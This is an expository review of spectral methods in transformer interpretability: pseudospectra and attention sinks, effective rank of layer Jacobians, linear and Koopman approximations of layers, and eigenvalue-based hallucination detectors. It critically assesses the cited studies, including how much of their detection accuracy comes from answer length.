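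Even this version omits the output–value weights and the MLPs. Averaging over heads makes the omission worse, because each sink head counts as much as any other head. When a token attends to the first token, the product replaces its content with the first token's, whereas in the real model the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream because the first token's value vector is small. The products show that eigenvalues are a bad guide to products of attention matrices, but they don't measure how much information survives in the model.

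### Removing the sink from Llama

Li also tested what causes the low deflated constants. A few coordinates of the residual stream have values thousands of times larger than usual, mainly at the first token. Earlier work had linked these massive activations to attention sinks. At every layer boundary, Li fixed the three largest of these coordinates at zero or at their median.

| Model | Attention to the first token | Deflated constant |
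|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.547 → 0.550 | 1.94 → 2.40 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.640 → 0.713 | 1.63 → 1.14 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.675 → 0.049 | 1.41 → 7.44 |

In Llama, the sink disappeared and the deflated constant rose to about the level of the null. The attention the sink had received spread over many tokens, and attention to the previous token hardly changed. Fixing three random coordinates instead had no visible effect. This is good evidence that Llama's sinks depend on the original three coordinates, though the sample was only eight texts. GPT-2 and Pythia evidently produce their sinks in another way.

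This experiment can't show whether the damping is useful to the model. Llama's loss rose from 3.2 to 14.1, which is worse than the 11.8 it would get by guessing uniformly among its roughly 128,000 tokens. But the same intervention also ruined GPT-2 and Pythia, where the sinks stayed in place, so the massive activations must do something else that these models need, and the same may be true in Llama. Li suggests that keeping the first token stabilises models on long texts because sinks damp transients, but this explanation remains a conjecture.

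Li also used checkpoints of Pythia-410m to see when the damping develops. It reached half its final strength after about 8 billion tokens of training, well after the main circuits had formed. In 202 of 213 damped heads, the sink appeared before the damping or together with it. In the smaller Pythia-160m, this held for 15 of 19 heads, which Li reports as a miss because it fell below his preset threshold of 90%. A strong sink forces the deflated constant down, so the opposite order would have been surprising.

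### A contest between two sets of features

Li preregistered a test of whether pseudospectra add anything to eigenvalues and simple statistics, such as attention to the first token and how spread out each row is. These baseline features were compared with a pseudospectral set, which contained the deflated constant, measures of the pseudospectrum and related quantities, including the Henrici departure. Li used regression to predict several properties of held-out heads. The pseudospectral features passed if they predicted a property better than the baseline did, or if adding them to the baseline clearly improved its predictions. The result had to hold for two ways of scaling the features.

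| Property to predict | GPT-2 small | Pythia-410m | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well token differences persist | Won | Won | Won |
| Size of the largest transient | Won | No | Won |
| Growth before decay | No | Won | No |
| Being a previous-token head | Won | No | Won |
| Being an induction head | No | No | No |
| Effect of ablating the head | No | No | No |

Li rightly included simple statistics in the first set, since eigenvalues alone would have been easy to beat. The pseudospectral features helped most consistently with persistence, although in GPT-2 and Pythia they improved on the first set only when added to it. In Llama they beat the first set on their own, explaining 45% of the variation against 42% under one scaling and 46% against 31% under the other.

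However, the first three properties describe attention matrices, so these successes show that one summary of a matrix predicts another. Li discounts the third for this reason, as the Kreiss theorem nearly guarantees a connection. Whether a head attends to the previous token is closer to behaviour, but anyone with $A$ can already read that from the weights just below the diagonal. The simple statistics were enough to identify induction heads.

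The study is a single-author preprint based on 8 to 32 texts per condition, and as of October 2026 there seems to be no independent replication. Perhaps its most useful result for interpretability is that neither set of features predicted which heads were important under ablation in any of the three models, and combining them did no better. Li had found the same for summaries of $W_{QK}$. He suspects that a head's importance depends on how it connects to the rest of the model, which no summary of a single matrix can capture.

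## What does the spectrum of a whole layer show?

The layer Jacobian includes the MLP, the normalisation and the skip connection, which the matrices of a single head leave out. Its spectrum describes how a layer responds to small changes in the residual stream. In trained models, the combined response of all layers is mostly concentrated in a few directions, which the eigenvalues of the individual layers don't show. So far, researchers have mostly described these spectra without testing whether they explain a model's predictions.

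### How a small change travels through the layers

Write $h_\ell$ for the stream vector that enters layer $\ell$, and $f_\ell$ for everything the layer adds to it. Then

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell), \qquad J_\ell = I + R_\ell$$

where $R_\ell$ contains the partial derivatives of $f_\ell$ and the identity matrix $I$ comes from the skip connection.

To follow a small change through several layers, we multiply their Jacobians. For two layers,

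$$(I + R_2)(I + R_1) = I + R_1 + R_2 + R_2R_1$$

Each of the four terms is a route the change can take: past both layers, through only the first, through only the second, or through both. Unlike the product of attention matrices across layers, this product includes what each layer writes to the residual stream.

Normalisation also affects $R_\ell$, because a layer divides its input by the input's length. Lengthening the input therefore hardly changes what the layer adds. Changes in other directions are divided by the same length, so long stream vectors tend to make $R_\ell$ small and $J_\ell$ close to the identity.

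### Measurements on three models

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, a May 2026 preprint, Fernando and Guitchounts computed Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text. OLMo's developers publish its random starting weights, so the untrained OLMo serves as a null model.

They ran each layer on the last token's vector alone. Softmax over a single attention score is always 1, so $W_{QK}$ has no effect and every head applies its $W_{OV}$ to that vector at full weight. In real text, a previous-token head would give that vector almost no weight. The MLP also receives a different input than it would in the full text. The results therefore describe a layer's MLP and output–value weights, but not how attention moves information between tokens.

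The eigenvalues come from the average of each layer's 1,000 Jacobians. An average can differ from every matrix that went into it. If a layer rotated a plane 90 degrees counterclockwise for half the inputs and 90 degrees clockwise for the other half, the average would be zero on that plane, as if the layer erased it.

Their main measure is the effective rank,

$$r = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

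where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values. If $k$ of them are equal and the rest are zero, $r = k$. In Llama, $r$ falls from about 436 for the last layer alone to 6.7 for the product of all 32 layers. In Gemma, the full product has an effective rank of 5.9. In OLMo it is about 42, compared with 326 before training. Fernando and Guitchounts describe OLMo's value as two orders of magnitude below initialisation, but for the full product the difference is a factor of 8. The true factor may be larger, because they kept only the 512 largest singular values for Llama and for OLMo's products. That puts a ceiling of 512 on $r$, and 436 and 326 are both close to it.

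Multiplying matrices lowers the effective rank even when nothing has been learned. A random 4,096 × 4,096 Gaussian matrix has an effective rank of about 2,480, while the product of 32 such matrices has an effective rank of about 190. Llama's effective rank of 6.7 is still far below 190, so the collapse is real, but it should be measured against 190 rather than 4,096.

They also conclude that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions survive to the end. This doesn't follow from the effective rank, which falls whenever a few directions grow much more than the others. If a product makes one direction 100 times longer and leaves the other 4,095 unchanged, no direction is lost, but the effective rank is only about 20.

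### Are the early layers rotations?

About 98% of the eigenvalues are complex in every layer of every model. This share alone is not a sign of learning, though Fernando and Guitchounts take it as evidence that trained transformers move information by rotating it. Most eigenvalues of a random matrix are complex too. Edelman, Kostlan and Shub proved in 1994 that an $n \times n$ matrix of independent Gaussian numbers has, on average, about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$ real eigenvalues. For $n = 4{,}096$ this is 51, which leaves 98.8% complex.

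The share of eigenvalues that are complex also doesn't show how much a layer rotates its input. Adding the identity to $R_\ell$ to get $J_\ell$ shifts every eigenvalue by 1 without changing its imaginary part. If $R_\ell$ is random and its eigenvalues have size at most 0.01, nearly all eigenvalues of $J_\ell$ are complex, but none corresponds to a rotation of more than 0.6 degrees. The positions of the eigenvalues are more informative. In the untrained OLMo, they cluster tightly around 1 in every layer after the first, and during training they spread out over the complex plane.

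The other argument for rotation uses self-alignment, the overlap between a layer's 64 strongest input directions and its 64 strongest output directions. Self-alignment is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 when the two sets of directions are unrelated. In Llama, it rises from 0.04 in layer 2 to 0.70 in layer 29, while the Henrici ratio falls from 0.91 to 0.47. A rotation is a normal matrix, so its Henrici ratio is 0, and it stretches every direction equally. Llama's early layers have high Henrici ratios and stretch some directions about a million times more than others. Fernando and Guitchounts call these layers near-pure rotators, but they much more closely resemble the earlier matrix that converts one feature into another with a gain of 3.

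Self-alignment rises with depth because the identity makes up more of $J_\ell$ as $R_\ell$ becomes relatively smaller, with the ratio of the norm of $R_\ell$ to that of $J_\ell$ falling from 0.96 to 0.52. Fernando and Guitchounts argue that the skip connection can't be the whole reason, because the self-alignment of $R_\ell$ stays below about 0.20 in every layer. This seems to me to support the opposite conclusion, because if $R_\ell$ is never close to symmetric, the symmetry of $J_\ell$ has to come from the identity.

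In a smaller study, the preliminary workshop paper *Analyzing Spectral Information of Transformers* (2025), Vo and Tong computed separate Jacobians for attention and the MLP in each layer of GPT-2. The largest singular value was high in the first and last layers and lower in between. The second singular value was closer to the first in attention than in the MLPs, which means that attention's strongest direction stands out less. Vo and Tong drew the opposite conclusion, that attention concentrates on fewer directions. They call the two measures "spectral radius" and "eigenvalue decay", although both come from singular values.

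### Removing the triangular part

The Schur form $J_\ell = Q(\Lambda + N)Q^*$ separates a layer's eigenvalues, $\Lambda$, from its triangular part, $N$, so we can change one and keep the other. For example, the earlier matrix with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.8 and a 10 in its corner has an effective rank of almost exactly 1, because nearly all its output lies along one direction. Deleting the 10 keeps the eigenvalues the same but raises the effective rank to 1.99.

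Fernando and Guitchounts did this to every layer's average Jacobian, multiplied the edited matrices together and computed the effective rank of the product.

| Model | $N$ removed | Unedited | $N$ doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

(The unedited values for Llama and OLMo differ a little from the earlier ones, presumably because the truncated calculation went through the layers in a different order.)

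Within each row, the layers have exactly the same eigenvalues in all three columns. So someone who knew every eigenvalue of every layer of Llama still couldn't tell whether the product has an effective rank of 45, 7 or 2.5. The same edit makes little difference in the untrained OLMo, so training is responsible for the effect of $N$.

Fernando and Guitchounts say that removing $N$ largely eliminates the bottleneck. That is fair for OLMo, where the effective rank without $N$ is near the ceiling of 512. In Llama and Gemma, it is 40 to 45, still well below the value of about 190 for a random product, so much of the collapse remains.

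In one of two control experiments, replacing $N$ with a random matrix of the same norm raised the effective rank to 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo, so the size of $N$ can't explain the collapse. The paper describes this control as preserving the eigenvalues, but adding a random matrix that isn't triangular changes them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of $N$'s structure.

The other control keeps each layer's $\Lambda$ and $N$ but replaces $Q$ with a random one, which preserves both the eigenvalues and the singular values of every layer. The effective rank was then 16.5 in Llama but 305 in OLMo. OLMo's collapse therefore depends mostly on how the directions of different layers fit together, which cannot be determined from the spectrum of any single layer. This fit is hard to detect with simpler measures. The overlap between one layer's 64 strongest output directions and the next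 layer's 64 strongest input directions was at chance in Llama and only twice chance in OLMo.

To rule out the skip connection as the cause, they repeated the edit on $R_\ell$ and got similar results. But this was bound to happen, because

$$J_\ell - I = Q(\Lambda - I + N)Q^*$$

Subtracting the identity doesn't change $N$, so removing $N$ is the same edit in both versions. But the factor by which Llama's effective rank rises changed from 6.4 to 7.7. This is probably because a matrix has many Schur forms, one for each order of the eigenvalues on the diagonal, and removing $N$ gives a different result for each.

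All these edits apply to a product of averaged matrices, not to the running model. They would be hard to transfer, because removing $N$ from a real matrix with complex eigenvalues generally leaves complex entries, and an ordinary network's weights are real. A more direct test would shift the running model's residual stream along the directions that the product amplifies most and least, and compare the effects on the model's predictions.

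### A linear map that is exact for one input

A Jacobian predicts how the output changes when the input changes slightly, but it generally doesn't reproduce the output. In the 2025 workshop paper *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden constructs a different matrix that does reproduce it.

The construction uses the fact that most nonlinear steps in a transformer multiply the input by a factor that depends on the input. Normalisation multiplies a vector by one over its size. Attention multiplies value vectors by the weights in $A$. The activation function Swish multiplies $x$ by a gate between 0 and 1, $\text{sigmoid}(x)$. If we run the model on a prompt and then freeze all these factors at the values they had, only linear steps are left, and the output is

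$$y = \sum_i M_i\, x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $M_i$ is a matrix for that token. This requires a model whose linear layers have no bias terms. For Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, Golden's matrices reproduced the final stream vector with a relative error below $10^{-13}$, which is close to rounding error.

A single Swish shows how the frozen map differs from a Jacobian. At $x = 2$, its output is 1.762. The frozen gate is 0.881, and $0.881 \times 2$ gives exactly this output. The derivative is 1.091, and $1.091 \times 2 = 2.18$, which is not the output. But if $x$ rises to 2.1, the output rises by 0.109, as the derivative predicts, while the frozen gate predicts 0.088. The frozen map therefore gives the correct output at the input where it was frozen, but not the correct change in output when that input changes.

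Exact reconstruction of one output is also easy. For any nonzero input $x$ and any output $y$, the matrix $y\,x^\top / \|x\|^2$ sends $x$ to $y$ exactly, regardless of how the model computed $y$. Golden's matrices contain more information because they come from the model's own weights. But they treat the attention weights and gates as given, so they can't explain why the model attended to a particular token or why a gate opened. This omits much of the explanation when a model finds the right word by attending to it.

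Golden states that each map is exact only for its own prompt and can be extremely different for a nearby input. We would therefore have to look for what the maps of many prompts have in common. He computed the maps for 100 short phrases and found that they are nearly rank one. For the first token, the average stable rank was 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B.

Golden also translated the singular vectors into tokens. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Qwen 3 14B predicts "only", and the lists for its later layers contain "only", "bridge", "highway" and "exit". They also contain Kuwait, Memphis and Edmonton. He interprets these as places with notable bridges, but that explanation would fit many cities.

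His steering experiment comes closest to a test on new inputs. He took the map for "The Golden Gate" from a middle layer, applied it to the embeddings of other prompts and mixed the result into that layer's output. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden presents three such examples as pilot results. They show that the map contains something about the bridge, but perhaps not much more. A map dominated by one output direction produces roughly that direction for any prompt, so applying it would be much like adding a fixed vector. Comparing steering by the map with steering by a fixed vector would show whether the rest of the map matters.

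### One map for many inputs

We can use least squares to fit a single matrix that describes a layer across many inputs. We collect stream vectors before the layer as the columns of $X$ and those after it as the columns of $Y$, then choose the $B$ that minimizes $\|Y - BX\|$. *CAST* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) did essentially this for each layer of four models and studied the singular values of $B$. In GPT-2, the number of singular values above a set fraction of the largest fell from 740 in layer 1 to 323 in layer 3, then rose to 756 in the last layer. Two other next-token models also showed a dip, but RoBERTa, which attends in both directions, didn't.

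Fu and colleagues interpret the dip as compression into abstract features. Their labels for GPT-2's layers, such as "syntax analysis", come from earlier research, not from these spectra. The singular values describe the late layers least well, because the fit gets worse with depth. The part it misses grows from about 11% of the output's norm in the first layer to 38% in the last.

Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) starts from the same kind of fit but uses the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $B$. It comes from fluid mechanics, where $X$ and $Y$ are successive snapshots of a flow. Its theoretical basis is the Koopman operator, which describes how functions of a state change instead of the state itself. This can make a nonlinear rule linear. For example, under the rule $x \to x^2$ with positive $x$, the logarithm of $x$ doubles. But such functions are hard to find for a transformer, and the studies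 here mostly use the stream's own coordinates. In that case, DMD is ordinary linear regression followed by an eigendecomposition.

In *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, Kayal and Dashti (2026) fitted one matrix to all layers of a model for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a collection of exam questions. For five subjects in Qwen2.5-3B, the relative error in predicting the next layer's vector averaged 0.190. Copying the previous layer's vector gave an error of 0.245, so most of the accuracy comes from the skip connection. A nonlinear version did much worse, with an error of at least 0.64.

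The 50 strongest eigenvectors depend on the subject. For 72% of subjects, the subject with the most similar eigenvectors was in the same broad category, such as humanities, against 24% by chance. This pattern may come from the stream vectors themselves rather than from how layers change them. Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that they didn't compare their method with a subject's average vector, and that their evidence is correlational.

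DMD can also run along the tokens of a text instead of the layers. *DMDIntel* (Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov, 2026) used it to rank the words that lead a fine-tuned model to classify a text as, say, hateful. Its rankings mostly agreed with GPT-4.1's better than other methods' rankings did. But GPT-4.1's rankings only reflect which words ought to matter, and the classifier may use different ones. A more faithful test is to mask the top-ranked words and measure how far the classifier's accuracy falls. In seven of nine comparisons, accuracy fell further when principal component analysis, which ignores word order, ranked the words, so modelling the dynamics added nothing on this test.

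The best-tested prediction from a layer's spectrum is whether training will diverge. In *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability*, Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) fitted a matrix to each layer before training and measured the share of eigenvalues with a magnitude close to 1. This share predicted which runs would diverge with an AUROC of 0.995 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Some of this accuracy may come from telling architectures apart, since the runs used different kinds of normalisation and those with one common kind never diverged.

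But Kim and colleagues also used a penalty to move the eigenvalues during training. In models without normalisation and with high learning rates, it cut the share of diverging runs from 66.7% to 12.5%. This is good evidence that the penalty stabilises training, and it fits their explanation that eigenvalues near 1 let disturbances persist. They limit that explanation to layers that are close to normal.

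## Can the spectrum of attention reveal that a model's answer is wrong?

Spectral features of attention can help detect wrong answers, but part of their apparent accuracy can come from answer length. The wrong answers here are hallucinations, fluent statements that are false or unsupported. Researchers usually measure a detector's accuracy by the AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen wrong answer higher than a randomly chosen right one.

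### From an attention matrix to a score

LapEigvals is the most direct attempt to detect errors from attention eigenvalues. Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, treat the attention matrix $A$ as a graph whose nodes are tokens and whose links are attention weights. Its Laplacian is $L = D - A$, where the diagonal matrix $D$ holds the average attention that each token receives from itself and the tokens after it. The causal mask makes $L$ lower-triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries:

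$$\lambda_j = \frac{1}{n-j+1}\sum_{i \ge j} A_{ij} \;-\; A_{jj}$$

Each eigenvalue is therefore the average attention a token receives minus the attention it gives itself, and nobody has to compute an eigendecomposition.

These numbers contain more information than the eigenvalues of $A$. On three tokens, a perfect previous-token head and a pure attention sink both have the eigenvalues 1, 0 and 0. Their Laplacian eigenvalues are 1/2, 0 and −1/3 for the previous-token head and 0, 0 and 0 for the sink. (The zeros in these idealised matrices stand for very small weights.)

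The method sorts each head's eigenvalues by size and keeps the $k$ largest, without recording which token each one belongs to. It also tends to discard the sink's eigenvalue, because the first token can attend only to itself, so its eigenvalue is its average received attention minus 1, which is never positive. With $k = 100$, the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B give 102,400 numbers per answer. Principal component analysis reduces these to 512, and a logistic regression trained on labelled answers converts them into a probability of hallucination.

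Binkowski and colleagues tested this on six question-answering datasets, with GPT-4o mini judging which answers were wrong. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on four of them:

| Features | Uses labels? | TriviaQA | HaluEval | CoQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-determinant of $A$, summed over heads | No | 0.532 | 0.589 | 0.493 | 0.541 |
| Log-determinant of $A$, each head separately | Yes | 0.842 | 0.827 | 0.769 | 0.814 |
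| Eigenvalues of $A$ | Yes | 0.843 | 0.819 | 0.782 | 0.833 |
| Eigenvalues of $L$ (LapEigvals) | Yes | 0.889 | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.829 |

The first row is the attention score from LLM-Check, a 2024 detector by Sriramanan and colleagues. For causal attention, the log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of each token's attention weight on itself. In the second row, a classifier receives the same quantity for each head, and the AUROC on TriviaQA rises from 0.53 to 0.84. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from using labels to learn which heads matter and in which direction. The Laplacian adds about 0.05 more.

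LapEigvals had the highest AUROC in 14 of 18 combinations of three models and six datasets. But all the baselines also use attention, so the comparison can't show whether attention is better evidence of a wrong answer than the model's output probabilities or hidden states. The LapEigvals classifier also loses accuracy on datasets it wasn't trained on, and it only works on models with the same number of layers and heads as the one it was trained on.

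### Detectors that use hidden states

LLM-Check has a second score, which it computes from the stream vectors of the answer. *Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026), a preprint from the software company Red Hat, describes the calculation. LLM-Check subtracts the average vector from each vector and computes the covariance matrix, whose eigenvalues measure how much the vectors vary in each direction. The score is the mean logarithm of these eigenvalues. If the vectors lie almost along one line, most eigenvalues are close to zero and the score is very low.

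*EigenTrack* (Ettori, 2025) computes similar eigenvalues over a sliding window of recent hidden states, along with the gaps between them, their entropy and their distance from the Marchenko–Pastur law, which gives the eigenvalues that random data would produce. A small recurrent network processes the sequence of these features as the model writes, so it can stop an answer that seems to be going wrong. Ettori reports higher AUROCs than earlier methods on HaluEval for Llama, Qwen, Mistral and LLaVa models.

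The same features can flag unfamiliar kinds of text. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026) describes a test that treats European legal documents as text outside the models' training data. That assumption is doubtful, because EU legislation is public and the models may well have seen a lot of it.

### A matrix and its transpose

Swapping the rows and columns of a square matrix changes neither its eigenvalues nor its singular values. Dahlem and colleagues use this to derive a limit on spectral detectors. Consider

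$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the first matrix, the second token reads from the first token, and in the second matrix this direction is reversed. Both matrices have eigenvalues 0 and 0 and singular values 1 and 0. Dahlem and colleagues call a measure orientation-blind if it gives the same value for a matrix and its transpose. Any measure computed only from eigenvalues and singular values must be orientation-blind.

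They also prove that a matrix and its transpose are the only pair that *all* orientation-blind measures fail to distinguish. This limit matters less for causal language models than for models such as BERT, which have no causal mask. Transposing a causal attention matrix would make earlier tokens attend to later ones, which the mask prevents, so a detector never has to tell the two apart.

Singular values on their own have a more practical weakness, because swapping two rows doesn't change them either. For example,

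$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

both have singular values $\sqrt2$, 1 and 0, and the mask allows both. The first is the previous-token head. In the second, the second token reads itself and the third reads the first.

Dahlem and colleagues list LapEigvals among the orientation-blind methods and describe its graph as symmetrised. But Binkowski and colleagues' formula isn't symmetric, because it averages over columns, not rows. It gives Laplacian eigenvalues of 0, 0 and 0 for a pure sink on three tokens, but 0, 1/2 and 1/3 for the sink's transpose. The theorem therefore doesn't seem to cover LapEigvals as originally defined.

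### Conductance and asymmetry

As an alternative, Dahlem and colleagues propose two measures with a clearer meaning. Conductance describes how easily attention crosses the narrowest cut in the graph. Draw every token twice, once as a reader and once as a source, and link reader $i$ to source $j$ with weight $A_{ij}$. Then divide the nodes into a group $S$ and the rest, $\bar S$. The conductance of this cut is

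$$\phi(S) = \frac{w(S, \bar S)}{\min(\operatorname{vol} S,\ \operatorname{vol} \bar S)}$$

where $w$ is the total weight of the links between the two groups, and the volume of a group is the sum of the link weights at its nodes. The conductance of the head is the lowest value over all cuts.

Suppose four tokens form two pairs, with no causal mask. Each token spreads 90% of its attention evenly over its own pair and 10% over the other. The links between the pairs have a total weight of 0.4 and each pair has a volume of 4, so the conductance of the cut between them is 0.1. If every token attended equally to all four, the conductance would be 0.5. Dahlem and colleagues expect errors both when conductance is very low, which indicates a bottleneck, and when it is very high, which indicates that attention is spread thinly.

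Finding the narrowest cut exactly takes too long for real texts, so they estimate it from the singular vectors of

$$M_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{\sqrt{c_j}}$$

where $c_j$ is the total attention that token $j$ receives. The second singular value $\sigma_2$ of $M$ also limits the conductance, through the Cheeger inequality:

$$\frac{\phi^2}{2} \le 1 - \sigma_2 \le 2\phi$$

In the example with two pairs, $\sigma_2$ is 0.8, so $1 - \sigma_2$ equals $2\phi$ exactly.

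The asymmetry coefficient uses the same symmetric and antisymmetric split as the work on $W_{QK}$, but applies it to $M$:

$$G = \frac{\left\|\tfrac12(M - M^\top)\right\|_F}{\|M\|_F}$$

$G$ doesn't capture the direction of asymmetry either, as Dahlem and colleagues point out. It measures only how asymmetric a matrix is, and both 2 by 2 matrices above have $G = 0.707$. In a causal model $G$ is even less informative. Every weight below the diagonal has a zero in the mirrored position above it, so $G$ equals the Henrici ratio of $M$ divided by $\sqrt2$ and depends only on how much of the squared weight lies on the diagonal.

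Dahlem and colleagues also tested whether their measures add information beyond the amount of attention each token receives. They compared each head with random matrices that preserve these amounts. Relative to this null model, conductance distinguished right from wrong answers barely better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.57, while $\sigma_2$ still reached 0.72 to 0.80. So conductance mostly reflects how unevenly tokens receive attention, but $\sigma_2$ contains information beyond that.

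### How much of the signal is length?

In some benchmarks, wrong answers are much longer than right ones, so any feature that changes with length can look like a good detector. Dahlem and colleagues found that response length alone has an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval, 0.74 on the medical questions in MedHallu, and 0.56 on TruthfulQA.

Many spectral features change with the length of the text. If a head attends equally to the current token and every earlier one, the $i$-th token's attention weight on itself is $1/i$. The average logarithm of these weights, a version of LLM-Check's attention score, is then −1.5 for a text of 10 tokens and −3.6 for one of 100.

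To control for this, Dahlem and colleagues sort the responses into groups of similar length, remove any remaining linear trend within each group, and average the groups' AUROCs. This lowers the AUROC by up to 0.28. The drop is 0.13 for conductance in Pythia-160M on HaluEval, about 0.09 for hidden-state features, and almost zero for the entropy of the model's output probabilities.

They report that conductance and $\sigma_2$ still reach 0.62 to 0.84. That range is flattering. For each feature, they used the correct labels to decide whether high or low values count as a sign of error, so no AUROC can fall below 0.5. Many of their results are also below 0.62. In this table, the first number in each cell is for the variation of $\sigma_2$ and the second is for LLM-Check's hidden-state score, both with length control:

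| Model | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | MedHallu |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 / 0.71 | 0.60 / 0.63 | 0.55 / 0.65 |
| BERT | 0.55 / 0.70 | 0.55 / 0.62 | 0.63 / 0.72 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.84 / 0.72 | 0.57 / 0.63 | 0.59 / 0.62 |
| Flan-T5 decoder | 0.69 / 0.72 | 0.53 / 0.59 | 0.56 / 0.60 |

Attention gives the best results on HaluEval in two of the models, but hidden states are more consistent. Controlling for length is also least reliable on HaluEval, because short responses are almost never wrong and long ones almost always are. On newer models with up to 8 billion parameters, conductance and $\sigma_2$ reached 0.66 to 0.79 on HaluEval and were weaker on the other two datasets. $G$ was mostly between 0.53 and 0.65, apart from two higher results on HaluEval.

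EigenTrack did poorly in these tests, scoring at most 0.63 on HaluEval and near chance in most other cases. But Dahlem and colleagues replaced its recurrent network with a linear classifier, so they didn't test the detector Ettori proposed.

Dahlem and colleagues didn't run LapEigvals, and there seems to be no published length-controlled test of it. Its classifier was trained on answers that the models wrote themselves, so the link between length and error may be weaker than in HaluEval's supplied responses. The link still deserves checking because, as Dahlem and colleagues note, another 2025 study by Janiak, Binkowski and others found that simple length rules can match complex detectors.

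### A signal that changes sign

Conductance is related to hallucination in opposite ways on two of the datasets. On HaluEval, 47.5% of hallucinated responses are in the third of responses with the lowest conductance, compared with 33% expected by chance. On MedHallu, 45.1% are in the third with the highest conductance. Dahlem and colleagues interpret this as two kinds of failure, with attention too concentrated in one dataset and too diffuse in the other.

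The paper's theory would have fit the opposite pattern just as well, because it allows errors at both extremes and doesn't determine in advance which dataset will have which. The paper nevertheless presents the reversal as a successful prediction. Length could also explain the reversal, because its correlation with hallucination changes sign too, from +0.70 on HaluEval to −0.21 on MedHallu. Controlling for length should remove most of this effect, but the direction of the signal was consistent across length groups in only 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

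The reversal is a serious problem for anyone without labelled data. If a rule that flags low conductance has an AUROC of 0.8 on one kind of question, and the signal is equally strong but reversed on another kind, the rule has an AUROC of 0.2 there and mostly ranks right answers as more suspicious than wrong ones. Dahlem and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 labelled examples are enough to set the direction and the threshold. That is manageable for a single, stable use, but a general chatbot receives many kinds of questions at once, and signals with opposite signs could cancel.

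### Separating sinks from routing

Attention sinks inflate the largest singular value of $A$, which reaches $\sqrt n$ for a pure sink. Viganò, Melzi and Ovsjanikov (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of Attention*, a preprint, correct for this with what they call the Token Difference Operator. In its simplest form it is

$$C^{-1} A^\top A$$

where $C$ is the diagonal matrix of the totals $c_j$. Its eigenvalues are the squared singular values of $M$, so it uses the same information as $\sigma_2$ and is orientation-blind as well.

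The largest eigenvalue is always 1 and corresponds to the part of the head's output that is the same at every position. The square root of the second-largest eigenvalue limits how much of the difference between the tokens' value vectors can remain in the output. This limit applies to a single use of $A$, so it suits a transformer better than limits based on powers of $A$.

An example with 100 tokens shows what the correction does. The first 50 attend only to the first token, and each of the other 50 attends to the token just before it. The nonzero eigenvalues of $A^\top A$ are then one 50 and fifty 1s. Viganò and colleagues summarise a spectrum by its participation ratio, which is $(\sum\lambda)^2/\sum\lambda^2$ divided by $n$. Before dividing by $n$, the result here is 3.9, as if the head read only about four different tokens. The Token Difference Operator has 51 eigenvalues equal to 1,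 which matches the 51 different tokens the head reads.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the corrected measures depended much less on sinks than most ordinary ones, and they tracked the variety in the heads' outputs more closely. A measure based on the diagonal of LapEigvals' Laplacian depended on sinks least but tracked this variety less closely.

Viganò and colleagues then build an uncertainty score, SAUQ, that needs no labels. In each of the middle layers, it selects one head that seems to route information from many tokens. After each new token, it updates a confidence value:

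$$c_t = 0.2\,p_t + 0.8\,s_t\,c_{t-1}$$

Here $c_t$ is the confidence, $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote, and $s_t$ is the head's participation ratio. If $p_t$ and the previous confidence are both 0.9, $c_t$ is 0.54 when $s_t = 0.5$ and 0.25 when $s_t = 0.1$. The final score averages the logarithm of the confidence over the answer and uses the value from the most uncertain layer.

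They score each method by how much the remaining answers improve after discarding the most uncertain ones, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. RAUQ, an earlier method, uses the same update but replaces $s_t$ with the attention to the previous token. Mean token entropy uses only the output probabilities.

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B, questions | Llama 3.1 8B, summaries | Qwen2.5 7B, questions | Qwen2.5 7B, summaries |
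|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAUQ | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| RAUQ | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

The clear gain is on Llama's summaries, and length again explains about half of it. When Viganò and colleagues compared summaries of similar length, the advantage over RAUQ fell from 0.093 to 0.046. It almost disappeared on a dataset of short dialogues. On news articles it remained and grew with article length, which fits their idea that the score detects trouble carrying information over long distances. They attribute only this remaining gain to long-range routing.

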